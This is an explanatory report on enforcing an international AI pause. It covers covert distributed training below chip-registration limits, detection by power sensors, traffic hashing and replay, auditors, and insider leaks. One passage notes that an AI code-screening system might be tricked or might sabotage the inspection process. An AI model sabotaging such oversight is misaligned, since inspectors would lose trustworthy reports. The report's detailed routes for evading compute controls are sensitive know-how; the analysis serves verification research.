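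Five hundred steps is optimistic, though, because the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the average of two good models can be worse than either. Epoch AI reports that the original experiments lost little quality at 500 steps. But *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights) and found a perplexity of 18.7 with an exchange every 100 steps, 22.7 at 500 and 28.2 at 1,000. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better.

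Newer systems exchange updates more often but compress them. A site can round each number to a few bits, send only the largest changes, and save the rest for a later update. Covenant-72B, a 2026 model, was trained with updates exchanged every 30 steps and compressed 146-fold. That would shrink the 200 GB in the example to 1.4 GB, which would take 11 seconds to send, or less than half a second per step.

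### What developers have trained this way

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s at 14 sites |
| Consilience (2025) | Nous Research | 40 billion | About 3 × 10^23 | – |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 participants at a time, with at least eight B200s each |
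| Decoupled DiLoCo test (2026) | Google DeepMind | 12 billion | – | Google sites in four US regions |
| Orion-100B (2026) | Macrocosmos | 100 billion | About 7 × 10^20 | 48 A100s in five US data centres |

The figures for Consilience and Orion-100B use a standard approximation of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data.

Covenant-72B is the strongest finished model of the group. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that anyone with the hardware could join or leave. Participants computed for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates over ordinary internet connections, so the chips were working 94.5% of the time. The resulting model roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% to Llama's 65.6% on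 MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but Llama did better on five of the other six tests. The comparison somewhat favours the newer model, because training data and methods had improved in the three years between the two models.

Other runs did less well. Consilience is four times the size of INTELLECT-1, but the version that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2% on MMLU, about the same as random guessing.

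Google DeepMind has shown that the method works well between a few large sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that a 12-billion-parameter model trained over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation of eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 Gbit/s of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbit/s for the conventional one. Models trained both ways had almost the same average benchmark score, 64.1% and 64.4%.

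*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) finds no meaningful loss with eight groups of chips and models of up to 9 billion parameters. The groups don't wait for each other, so training continues when one fails, and they can use different generations of chip. Both features would suit a covert project with a mix of hidden hardware.

Orion-100B instead split the model itself, so that each chip held only a slice of it. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the run reached about 65% of the speed the same chips would reach side by side. The company stopped the run after two days to save money, so the run showed that the system could operate at that size, but not that it could produce a good model.

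All these runs used far less computing than frontier models. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest run to that point had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, which finished a few months later, used about 1/140 of the computing that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5.

The limits in the MIRI draft are much closer. Covenant-72B used almost half the 10^24 FLOP at which the draft's ban begins, and 48 times the amount that needs inspectors' approval. However, eight B200s equal about 18 H100s, so every participant would have had to register.

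### How far the method could scale

Epoch AI expects that developers could combine existing techniques to train much larger models over the internet, and sees the supply of hardware as the main obstacle. Since 2020, the largest internet training runs have grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the trends will continue, and thinks internet training is unlikely to catch up this decade.

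Epoch AI infers from the size of past public networks that today's training networks have room to grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that speed, a network could complete a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4, in 100 days. Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a one-gigawatt AI data centre and a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

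A pause would change this forecast. If the frontier stood still, growth of 20-fold a year would close a thousandfold gap in a little over two years. But a covert project couldn't grow as Folding@home and Bitcoin did, by openly inviting anyone to join, so its size would depend on how many chips it had hidden.

A distributed network would also lose more computing as it added sites. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one copy of the model to eight had the same effect as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern held, a network of 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a single data centre for the same result. The loss appears to shrink as models get larger, which may be why Google DeepMind saw almost no loss with eight groups.

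A state could limit the loss by using a few medium-sized sites. Ten sites with 3,000 H100s each would draw about 4 megawatts apiece, near the bottom of the range where satellite detection becomes unreliable. At 40% utilisation and with the 1.5-fold loss, together they would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five months and one of 10^27 FLOP in four years. Companies may openly do the same with much larger sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen of them, thousands of kilometres apart.

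### The gap in MIRI's 16-chip limit

The MIRI draft's registration rule covers any chips "networked to perform workloads together", so it already forbids a large secret run at many small sites, but enforcing it is difficult. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) acknowledges that someone could divide thousands of chips among sites too small to register. If inspectors found one site, its owner could deny that it belonged to anything larger. The draft also counts chips as one cluster if the links between them exceed 25 Gbit/s. MIRI chose this threshold because it expected slower connections to be impractical for training.

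The full study came out in May. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a simulator to estimate what a well-funded developer could do with sites of at most 16 H100-equivalents and connections of 0.1 Gbit/s. The developer has about two years. Rahman bases that deadline on the idea that a very long run is pointless if someone who starts later, with better chips and methods, would finish first:

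longest useful run = 1 ÷ (growth in hardware efficiency + growth in software efficiency + growth in spending)

At current growth rates, the formula gives a limit of about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a pause would slow the annual rates to 6%, 50% and 3%, which extends the limit to 740 days.

The simulator then subtracts the losses from splitting the work. Exchanging updates infrequently wastes 2–10% of the computing in the cases Rahman considers, and compressing them wastes about 1%. Drift between the copies usually wastes much more, 10–85%. A further adjustment is needed because a small site can hold only a small model, and training a small model on an enormous amount of text gives a worse result than using the same computing to train a larger one.

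The table shows the cheapest arrangements the simulator found. The first column accounts for the losses from splitting the work, and the last column also accounts for the small model.

| Size of run | Sites | Total H100-equivalents | Hardware cost | Equivalent well-balanced run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 540 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
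| 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) | 101 | 1,600 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 9,900 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | 75,000 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

Rahman concludes that a developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold without owning a site large enough to require registration. This is most worrying for the low thresholds. Going from 34 sites to 4,706 multiplies the cost by more than 120 but improves the final model only as much as roughly tripling the training compute would. The 75,000 H100s in the last row could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks if they were in a single data centre.

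The upper rows of the table are also better supported than the lower ones. Rahman based the main loss estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, but the largest cases use up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B, a check at a larger size, did better than the simulator had assumed. On the other hand, Rahman assumes that the developer has enough good training data and can operate for two years without being caught.

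MIRI responded by adding a limit on memory. A model has to fit in the memory of the chips that train it, and some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay below the computing limit with more than three times the memory of 16 H100s. Under the revised draft, any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s, must also register. This reduces the largest model that an unregistered site can train from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion.

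According to MIRI's April summary, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. The May report gives the same increase in sites but puts the extra cost at roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. That adds about $15 million to a $31 million budget, which is too little to deter a government. The rise from 34 sites to around 170 matters more than the added cost.

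The size of the effect also depends on connection speed. At 0.3 Gbit/s instead of 0.1, the simulator's cheapest arrangement for 10^25 FLOP already complies with the memory limit, so the new rule would not raise its cost, although this arrangement produces a poorer model. MIRI's summary says the amendment closes the loophole. The results better fit Rahman's more cautious description, that the amendment makes evasion expensive and complicated but still possible.

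### More sites, more to notice

Dividing a project makes each site harder to see but gives enforcers more sites to find. Suppose that each one has a 1% chance of coming to light during the run, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^n for n sites:

| Sites | Chance that at least one comes to light |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2% |
| 34 | 29% |
| 170 | 82% |
| 625 | 99.8% |

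On these assumptions, the memory limit raises the chance that inspectors find at least one site in a 10^25 FLOP run from 29% to 82%. Real sites would share suppliers and staff, so their risks of discovery would not be independent. The first discovery would also need to lead inspectors to the other sites. Rahman expects that evidence from one site often could lead them there. But he notes that training runs using newer methods continue when a site drops out, so inspectors would have to visit all suspected sites at once.

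Every site needs people to install and repair it, and any of them might reveal the project. MIRI's summary describes tens of thousands of sites with technicians visiting each one, and argues that nobody could keep such an operation secret. The simulator gives much smaller numbers of sites, and at 10^24 FLOP the argument hardly applies because two sites are enough. Repairs might also be rare at any one site. At the fault rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a site with 16 chips would have a fault about once every four months, though a network of 4,706 such sites would have around 36 faults a day.

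Hardware purchases are easier to trace than small sites. A private company would struggle to spend $441 million on AI hardware without anyone noticing, although a state could hide the spending in a military budget. Splitting work across sites also uses chips less efficiently, so a project can do less with a fixed stock of hidden chips, which makes a good chip census more valuable. Future chips could be built so that their location can be verified. A trusted server would send each chip a signal and time the reply. Because the signal can't travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Most existing chips don't have this feature, and manufacturers can't easily add it to them.

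Network traffic is a weak clue, even when there are many connections between sites. Rahman estimates that each site would need less than 40 megabits per second (Mbit/s), below the average upload speed of an American home, and almost all internet traffic is encrypted. The report therefore rates traffic monitoring as having very little effect against anyone. It rates whistleblower rewards and chip registries with location checks as highly effective against non-state groups, but rates none of the six countermeasures it considers as highly effective against a state.

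### Running a finished model at many sites

Inference is much easier to divide than training. Each site needs a copy of the weights and a supply of tasks, but the copies don't have to be synchronized. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, takes up 671 GB at one byte per parameter. That is about half the memory of 16 H100s, so a site below both of MIRI's limits could run the whole model. Sending the weights to the site over a 100 Mbit/s line would be a one-time transfer of about 15 hours. After that the traffic could be mostly text, and 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, would take only 0.3 Mbit/s.

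A hundred sites can do about a hundred times as much work as one if the work divides into separate tasks, but they can't speed up a single long chain of reasoning in the same way. If a model is too big for one site, several sites can each hold part of it, but this is slow. BigScience's *Petals*, which splits models among volunteers' computers, produces up to six tokens a second with Llama 2 70B and four with the larger Falcon 180B. That is fast enough for a conversation but would severely hamper large-scale research.

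Some post-training can be split across sites almost as well as inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Generating the attempts can take most of the computing, and other sites can do it with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to improve a 32-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-2. According to Epoch AI, the machines making the attempts did four times as much computing as those updating the weights.

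Small sites are much less of a handicap for a project that already has a strong model, because it can skip pre-training, the stage that needs the most communication. The weights of many capable models are already public. Under the MIRI draft, post-training such a model becomes illegal at 10^23 FLOP, which a single site with 16 H100s would reach in about six months.

MIRI's memory limit was a response to secret training and does little to limit inference, because a complete copy of a large model can fit under it. The rule about chips networked to work together might not help either, because sites that run separate copies on separate tasks hardly need to communicate. Rahman leaves ordinary small servers unregistered to avoid burdening their owners, so an inspector who found one running a permitted model might have no grounds for suspicion.

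Enforcers would then depend mainly on counting chips. A network of 1,000 such sites would need 16,000 H100-equivalents, near the bottom of MIRI's range of 10,000 to 500,000 for how many might escape monitoring.

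## Prohibited research on few chips or inside declared data centres

Counting chips does little to catch a researcher who needs only eight, or a company that does prohibited research on chips it has declared. In both cases there may be no hidden data centre to find, so enforcers have to work out what people and computers are doing in ordinary offices or at sites they already inspect.

### Why an agreement would restrict research

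Algorithms and training data could still improve under a limit on chips, so the MIRI draft also bans "restricted research", meaning research that would advance AI capabilities or weaken verification. The ban would cover new training methods for general-purpose models, and Scher suggests it might extend to decentralised training and the design of better AI chips. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would stay legal. MIRI acknowledges that it does not yet have a specific, workable definition of restricted research.

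Scher and colleagues worry partly about steady progress. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, a limit that is meant to prevent the same models has to fall just as fast:

limit after t years = original limit ÷ g^t

Historically, g has been about 3. In a study of distributed training, Rahman assumed g would be 1.5 under a pause that slowed research. The table applies both rates to the draft's ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP and its limit of 16 H100s for unregistered clusters.

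| Years | FLOP limit, g = 3 | H100s, g = 3 | FLOP limit, g = 1.5 | H100s, g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 16 | 10^24 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 | 6.7 × 10^23 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 | 3.0 × 10^23 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 0.07 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 0.0003 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 0.3 |

At the historical rate, the cluster limit would drop below one H100 during the third year, and inspectors would soon have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try. After a little over four years at the historical rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no permission, would produce a model as good as a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP does today. At the slower rate, that would take about eleven years.

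Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Enforcers could anticipate steady progress and lower the limits in time, but a jump might give them little warning. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little computing that limits on chips would hardly matter.

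### What researchers can discover on a few chips

Researchers need computing for their experiments, so a cap on chips might slow them down even without a ban on the research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea on 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total FLOP of the experiments and the speed of the hardware.

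About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, and about half with no more total computing than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, which is around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s could do that much in four days. They fit in one server, draw about 8 kilowatts and cost roughly $250,000. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

The MIRI draft allows more than this. By MIRI's reading of the same data, about two-thirds of the innovations used less hardware than 16 H100s, and about two-thirds used less than 10^22 FLOP, so the draft's chip rules alone would have blocked only about a third. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, concludes that caps on computing probably need to be combined with other measures, such as laws.

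These figures probably understate the computing power that research needs. They cover only the experiments in the published papers, so they miss failed attempts and much of the later work that showed an idea still helped in a large model. They also exclude methods that companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not published. But researchers with few chips would use them more carefully and might look for ideas that suit small models.

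Computing requirements are also rising. Among innovations that needed significant computing, the total computation used grew about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware speed roughly doubled annually. If both trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. Part of the increase may be due to researchers having more chips available.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to think that a small laboratory would benefit less from better algorithms. The researchers trained older and newer designs at several sizes and measured how much computing the newer ones saved. At small scales, they could account for less than a 100-fold saving between 2012 and 2023, whereas an earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold saving for the field as a whole.

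Much of the difference came from improvements that save more as models grow. For a run of about 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold total saving. Switching from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers contributes a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. These numbers are extrapolations, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and other post-training methods, which have become much more important since 2023.

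Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing could slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use, because a valuable idea may look unimpressive in a small test. For example, researchers at first misjudged how to balance model size against the amount of training text, partly because their test models were too small.

The transformer is a counterexample, because no chip limit would have stopped the project that produced it. By Barnett's estimate, the experiments in the original paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A single H100 could repeat them all in little more than a day. The transformer had by far the largest effect of any discovery in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, although it took much larger projects to show how valuable it was.

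With only a few chips, using a discovery is harder than making one. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) presents DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that algorithms can keep improving when hardware doesn't. The model took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while the comparable Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips. But training DeepSeek-V3 on only 16 of the chips DeepSeek used would have taken about 20 years. A small secret team is therefore most worrying if it can pass its results to a project with many hidden chips, or use them on declared chips.

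### Checking what declared chips are doing

The MIRI draft lists approved methods for training runs above 10^22 FLOP to keep new algorithms off declared chips. Inspectors would check submitted code against the list, probably with software. The list contains all major known methods by default, so an unlisted method would be evidence of restricted research. Scher considers this check especially valuable because the largest data centres would be monitored. However, the check can't cover hidden chips.

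The list helps only if the submitted code is the code that ran. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes how rival countries could check this without seeing each other's secrets. Devices on a data centre's network cables would compute hashes of the traffic, which are short codes that change if the data change but don't reveal them. The other country would receive only the hashes, and the owner would keep the data.

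Later, the other country picks some of the hashes at random. The owner has to feed the matching data into an isolated set of computers at the site, including some that each side trusts. The computers run the work again, compare the results with the record and release only a verdict. If the owner can't produce data that match a hash, the site fails the check.

Random checks can cover a large data centre at modest cost. If a fraction p of the work is falsely declared and inspectors check n samples, their chance of finding at least one false declaration is

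1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the work is prohibited (p = 1%), 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding a violation, however large the data centre is. A big forbidden training run would therefore be hard to pass off as permitted work. A small research project would be harder to detect. Eight chips in a data centre of 100,000 do about 0.008% of the work, so inspectors would need around 37,000 checks for the same 95% chance. Cankaya expects automated systems to screen millions of items a day, so that number may be achievable. But the formula assumes that checking a violation always reveals it.

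Network devices also protect better against secret training than against secret research. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) explains that devices at the edge of a data centre make it hard to get the results of forbidden work out unnoticed, but don't directly prevent the work. Cankaya thinks engineers could realistically limit leaks through other channels, such as radio signals, to less than a kilobit per second. At one kilobit per second, leaking the weights of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 170 years, but leaking a page of text describing a successful experiment would take only 16 seconds. Inspectors would therefore have to notice the experiment itself to stop secret research.

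Power measurements might reveal hidden training, because training and inference draw current in different patterns. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23 hours of current. A program given only examples of permitted work then flagged whatever looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. In a separate test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

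In two earlier studies from 2026, which Kimpson summarises, programs learned from examples to recognise training. The programs reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but detection fell as low as 43% for one disguise that was not among the examples. Kimpson's approach avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on knowing the disguise in advance.

The program would still be difficult to use at scale. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large training run would stand out from these because it would trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once, but an experiment on eight chips would not stand out.

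Inspectors also need a reference recording that contains only permitted work. When Kimpson mixed 90 seconds of training into about half an hour of the reference recording, the program stopped detecting one form of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The test used a single chip and a small model, and it did not include an operator who studies the detector and then adjusts a disguise.

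Even a perfect detector of training could not fully establish whether prohibited research was taking place. Scher doubts that most realistic definitions of restricted research would match a distinction as simple as training versus inference. A prohibited experiment could produce the same power sensor readings as a permitted one.

### How much of this is ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers work that uses thousands of chips for months, so it doesn't address small experiments. Even for work on that scale, according to the study, states could probably get around network devices, power sensors and security features in chips until engineers have done much more development and testing. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work.

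In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues estimated that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could do so after five years of serious effort. New monitoring features inside chips would take several years to design and spread. Separate devices attached to existing equipment might take as little as several months of focused work, which is why much of the work from 2026 concentrates on them.

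Reproducing declared work exactly is hard because chips round numbers at each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Cankaya has reproduced this rounding for inference with a 4-billion-parameter model by tracking details such as how many requests the chips processed together. Training is harder to reproduce, and *OVIG* (2026), a study of how to check training done by an outside provider, finds that exact replay is hard to use on systems tuned for speed.

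Cryptographic proofs could eventually replace replay. They would let an owner prove which computation ran without revealing the data, but *OVIG* says they still take too much computation for routine use with large models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that proofs of training and tamper-proof monitoring processors both need more research and development.

| Check on declared chips | State of the method in 2026 |
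|---|---|
| Switch chips off and confirm that they stay off | Possible now, but the chips do no useful work |
| Measure the power supply | Laboratory test on one chip |
| Record hashes of network traffic | Detailed design; a demonstrator would take a small team a few months |
| Run declared inference again | Proof of concept with a small model |
| Run declared training again | Hard to do exactly on fast systems |
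| Prove cryptographically what ran | About 13 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model to process 2,048 tokens once |
| Build new monitoring features into chips | Several years away |

Koopmanschap and Barten are confident that declared sites will stay controllable because inspectors could shut one down if doubts remain. Under an agreement that began today, inspectors would have to shut sites down often or have constant access to the chips. Either would make it harder to keep existing AI services running, which is a commitment in the MIRI draft.

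### Auditors, code review and their costs

Chip measurements can't show what an experiment was for, so Scher also considers how to monitor the organisations most capable of restricted research. Twelve of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue apply to these organisations, including placing full-time auditors inside companies such as OpenAI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similarly had resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

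A few auditors can't read all the code that a large company writes, so Scher would have an AI system screen it, along with experiment logs and research documents. The system would report only possible violations to inspectors, which would protect trade secrets better than letting foreign officials read everything. But inspectors would need proof that all the relevant code went through the system. They would also have to trust that it was competent, that nobody could trick it, and that it was not trying to sabotage the process.

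Auditors and software can enforce a ban on research only if someone has defined what it covers. FlashAttention, one of the innovations in Barnett's list, gives the same mathematical result as earlier software but uses the chip more efficiently. A company that only served existing models would want it to reduce costs, but it would also make a secret training run cheaper. A strict definition of prohibited research would therefore forbid a lot of ordinary engineering, while a loose one would allow methods useful for secret training.

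Some other mechanisms intrude more on privacy. Inspectors could oversee monitoring software on employees' computers, or require researchers to work in secure rooms without their own phones. Classifiers could scan every prompt and answer on declared chips for signs of restricted research. Many AI companies already scan for misuse, but a treaty would extend this to all users and require companies to prove to outsiders that they had scanned everything. Since inference needs few chips, scanning would give high confidence only if it covered almost every cluster.

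Science would also become less open. Scher proposes that researchers in high-risk fields register their plans in advance and submit their results for review before publication. American law already classifies nuclear weapon designs by default and allows the government to keep some patent applications secret. Computer scientists, however, often share unfinished code publicly, and those in high-risk fields would have to stop doing so.

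The AI Futures Project would instead have companies publish their methods. Publication lets outsiders see what the declared projects are doing, but it also gives any covert project the same algorithms. If the methods were secret, a covert project would have to discover the algorithms itself or steal them. Scher cautions that theft might not be difficult, because an important algorithm can be a small piece of knowledge.

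Scher also warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Much of the burden would fall on law-abiding companies. A secret state team would not register its plans or submit its code, so enforcers would depend mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find it.

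## Insiders who build a secret project and insiders who expose it

A covert project can hide its chips from inspectors, but not from the people who work there. Scher expects whistleblowing and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding such projects. Insiders are people whose jobs give them access to AI work, or knowledge of it, that outsiders lack. They can include researchers, officials, data-centre technicians and suppliers' staff. Insiders can help a covert project by bringing it rare skills, unpublished algorithms or a copy of a model's weights, or by diverting chips, as prosecutors allege Super Micro employees did. They can also end it by telling a foreign government where it is.

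### How many people matter

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the contributors that six developers credited for recent models, from 168 for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, and got 2,708. They then raised the total to account for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which don't publish enough detail for a count.

The number of people critical to frontier development is probably in the hundreds. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. Credits for individual models suggest a similar scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counted 287 contributors to GPT-4, of whom OpenAI listed 85 as "core", and 529 contributors to Llama 3, of whom Meta listed 222 as "core". The two companies define "contributor"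 and "core" differently, and their lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain the data centres.

Such a small workforce is fairly easy to watch. The MIRI draft would let inspectors interview former frontier researchers and track where they work. If 100 of them left their jobs for unexplained government posts, someone would probably notice. But a country with its own frontier company might not need to recruit widely. DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model lists only 199 authors, so one company's staff could be enough for a serious project.

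A pause would put many AI researchers out of work. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs so they would be less likely to help other countries build weapons. Governments could do the same for AI researchers, and paying 5,000 salaries would cost much less than a single large data centre.

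### What spies saved the Soviet Union

Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, show how much insiders can do for a rival. They passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, according to the study *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, and the second copy reassured Soviet leaders that the first was not American disinformation. The Soviet Union copied the design for its first test in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

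Historians disagree about how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project. David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it, which implies a saving of two to three years. Michael Gordin doubts that it saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received, but he agrees that it removed a lot of uncertainty. The study favors Holloway's estimate, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, but calls it more of a guess than a calculation.

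The stolen design also weakened the West's control of materials. The United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore. The Soviet Union's poorer ore was adequate for making plutonium, but a uranium bomb would have been slower and more expensive to build with it. Stolen algorithms could weaken controls on AI chips in a similar way. Better algorithms have historically cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year. At that rate, a covert project that stole methods two years ahead of its own could get the same result with a ninth of the computing.

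Spies could not supply everything. The Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium, and Holloway argues that it could use the stolen information only because its own scientists were so advanced. Some expertise is hard to write down, such as a good researcher's sense of which experiments are worth trying. A state can recruit the researcher instead, but it may not trust someone who has just changed sides. For this reason, the Soviet Union made limited use of the spies it brought home from the Manhattan Project.

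A thief gains more from model weights than from a bomb design, because the weights are the finished product. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) points out that anyone with unrestricted access could easily copy them, even though the files can run to terabytes. If the model could do AI research, the thief would also have much of the expertise that Soviet spies could not write down.

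Companies can reduce this risk by restricting access. After Edward Snowden leaked secrets from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, the agency began requiring two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks. Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND report on protecting AI models, told AI Frontiers that most work in AI laboratories doesn't require direct access to the weights of the best model.

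Screening staff is harder. Most of the Manhattan Project spies acted out of ideology, and the project needed talented scientists too much to turn away all those with communist sympathies. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that AI spies might act out of nationalism, for money, or because they believe software should be open to all. But excluding people because of where they were born can backfire. Nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, by one measure that AI Frontiers cites. During the Cold War, the United States deported the Chinese-born aerospace engineer Qian Xuesen over unproven allegations of spying, and he then built missiles for China.

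### Secret programmes that insiders exposed

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear research centre near Dimona, smuggled in a camera, took 57 photographs, and in 1986 told his story to the *Sunday Times* in London. From his account, experts estimated that Israel had enough plutonium for about 150 nuclear weapons. Construction of the centre had begun 28 years earlier, and most intelligence agencies think Israel had its first weapons by the 1960s, so the disclosure came about two decades too late to prevent them. The public learned much more about the size of the programme, but the disclosure didn't stop it. Israel still neither confirms nor denies having the weapons. Israeli agents abducted Vanunu in Italy, and he spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

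The Soviet germ-weapons programme is a more worrying precedent because of its size. Biopreparat, an agency founded in 1974 that posed as a civilian organisation, employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior biologist there, defected to Britain and revealed that the programme was ten times larger than Western governments had suspected. Biopreparat's second-in-command, Kanatjan Alibekov (now Ken Alibek), defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account.

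Biopreparat had been running for 15 years when Pasechnik defected. His disclosure had more effect than Vanunu's. Britain and the United States pressed Moscow in private, and their experts visited several sites in 1991. The following year, President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed and ordered it to end. The Soviet Union had collapsed by then, so the defectors deserve only part of the credit.

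A warning after 15 years would come too late if the AI project needed only two. The secrecy argument therefore depends on how likely someone is to talk in the first months or years.

### The arithmetic of leaks

The formula for random checks on declared chips also works for leaks. If each of N people has the same independent yearly chance p of exposing a project, the chance of exposure within t years is:

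1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

If each person on a 500-person project independently has a 0.1% chance per year of exposing it, the chance of exposure within two years is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. With 50 people, it is about 10%.

The 0.1% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimates p from three real secrets that insiders revealed. The lowest rate, about 0.0004% a year, came from the NSA's mass surveillance of internet users, which Snowden exposed after about six years. The highest, 0.0245% a year, came from unreliable forensic work at the FBI, which a scientist there exposed after about six years. The table shows the results of the formula above at these rates for a two-year project.

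| Yearly chance per person | 50 people | 500 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (illustration) | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.0245% (FBI laboratory) | 2% | 22% | 91% |
| 0.0004% (NSA surveillance) | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |

Grimes wanted to show that enormous hoaxes, such as a faked Moon landing, would soon be exposed. But his model also suggests that a project with a few hundred people could stay secret. At the model's lowest leak rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with only a 5% chance of exposure.

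However, that rate is probably too low for a covert AI project. Grimes chose assumptions that favoured the conspirators, and counted all 30,000 NSA employees as knowing about the surveillance. If only 3,000 knew, the rate would be ten times higher.

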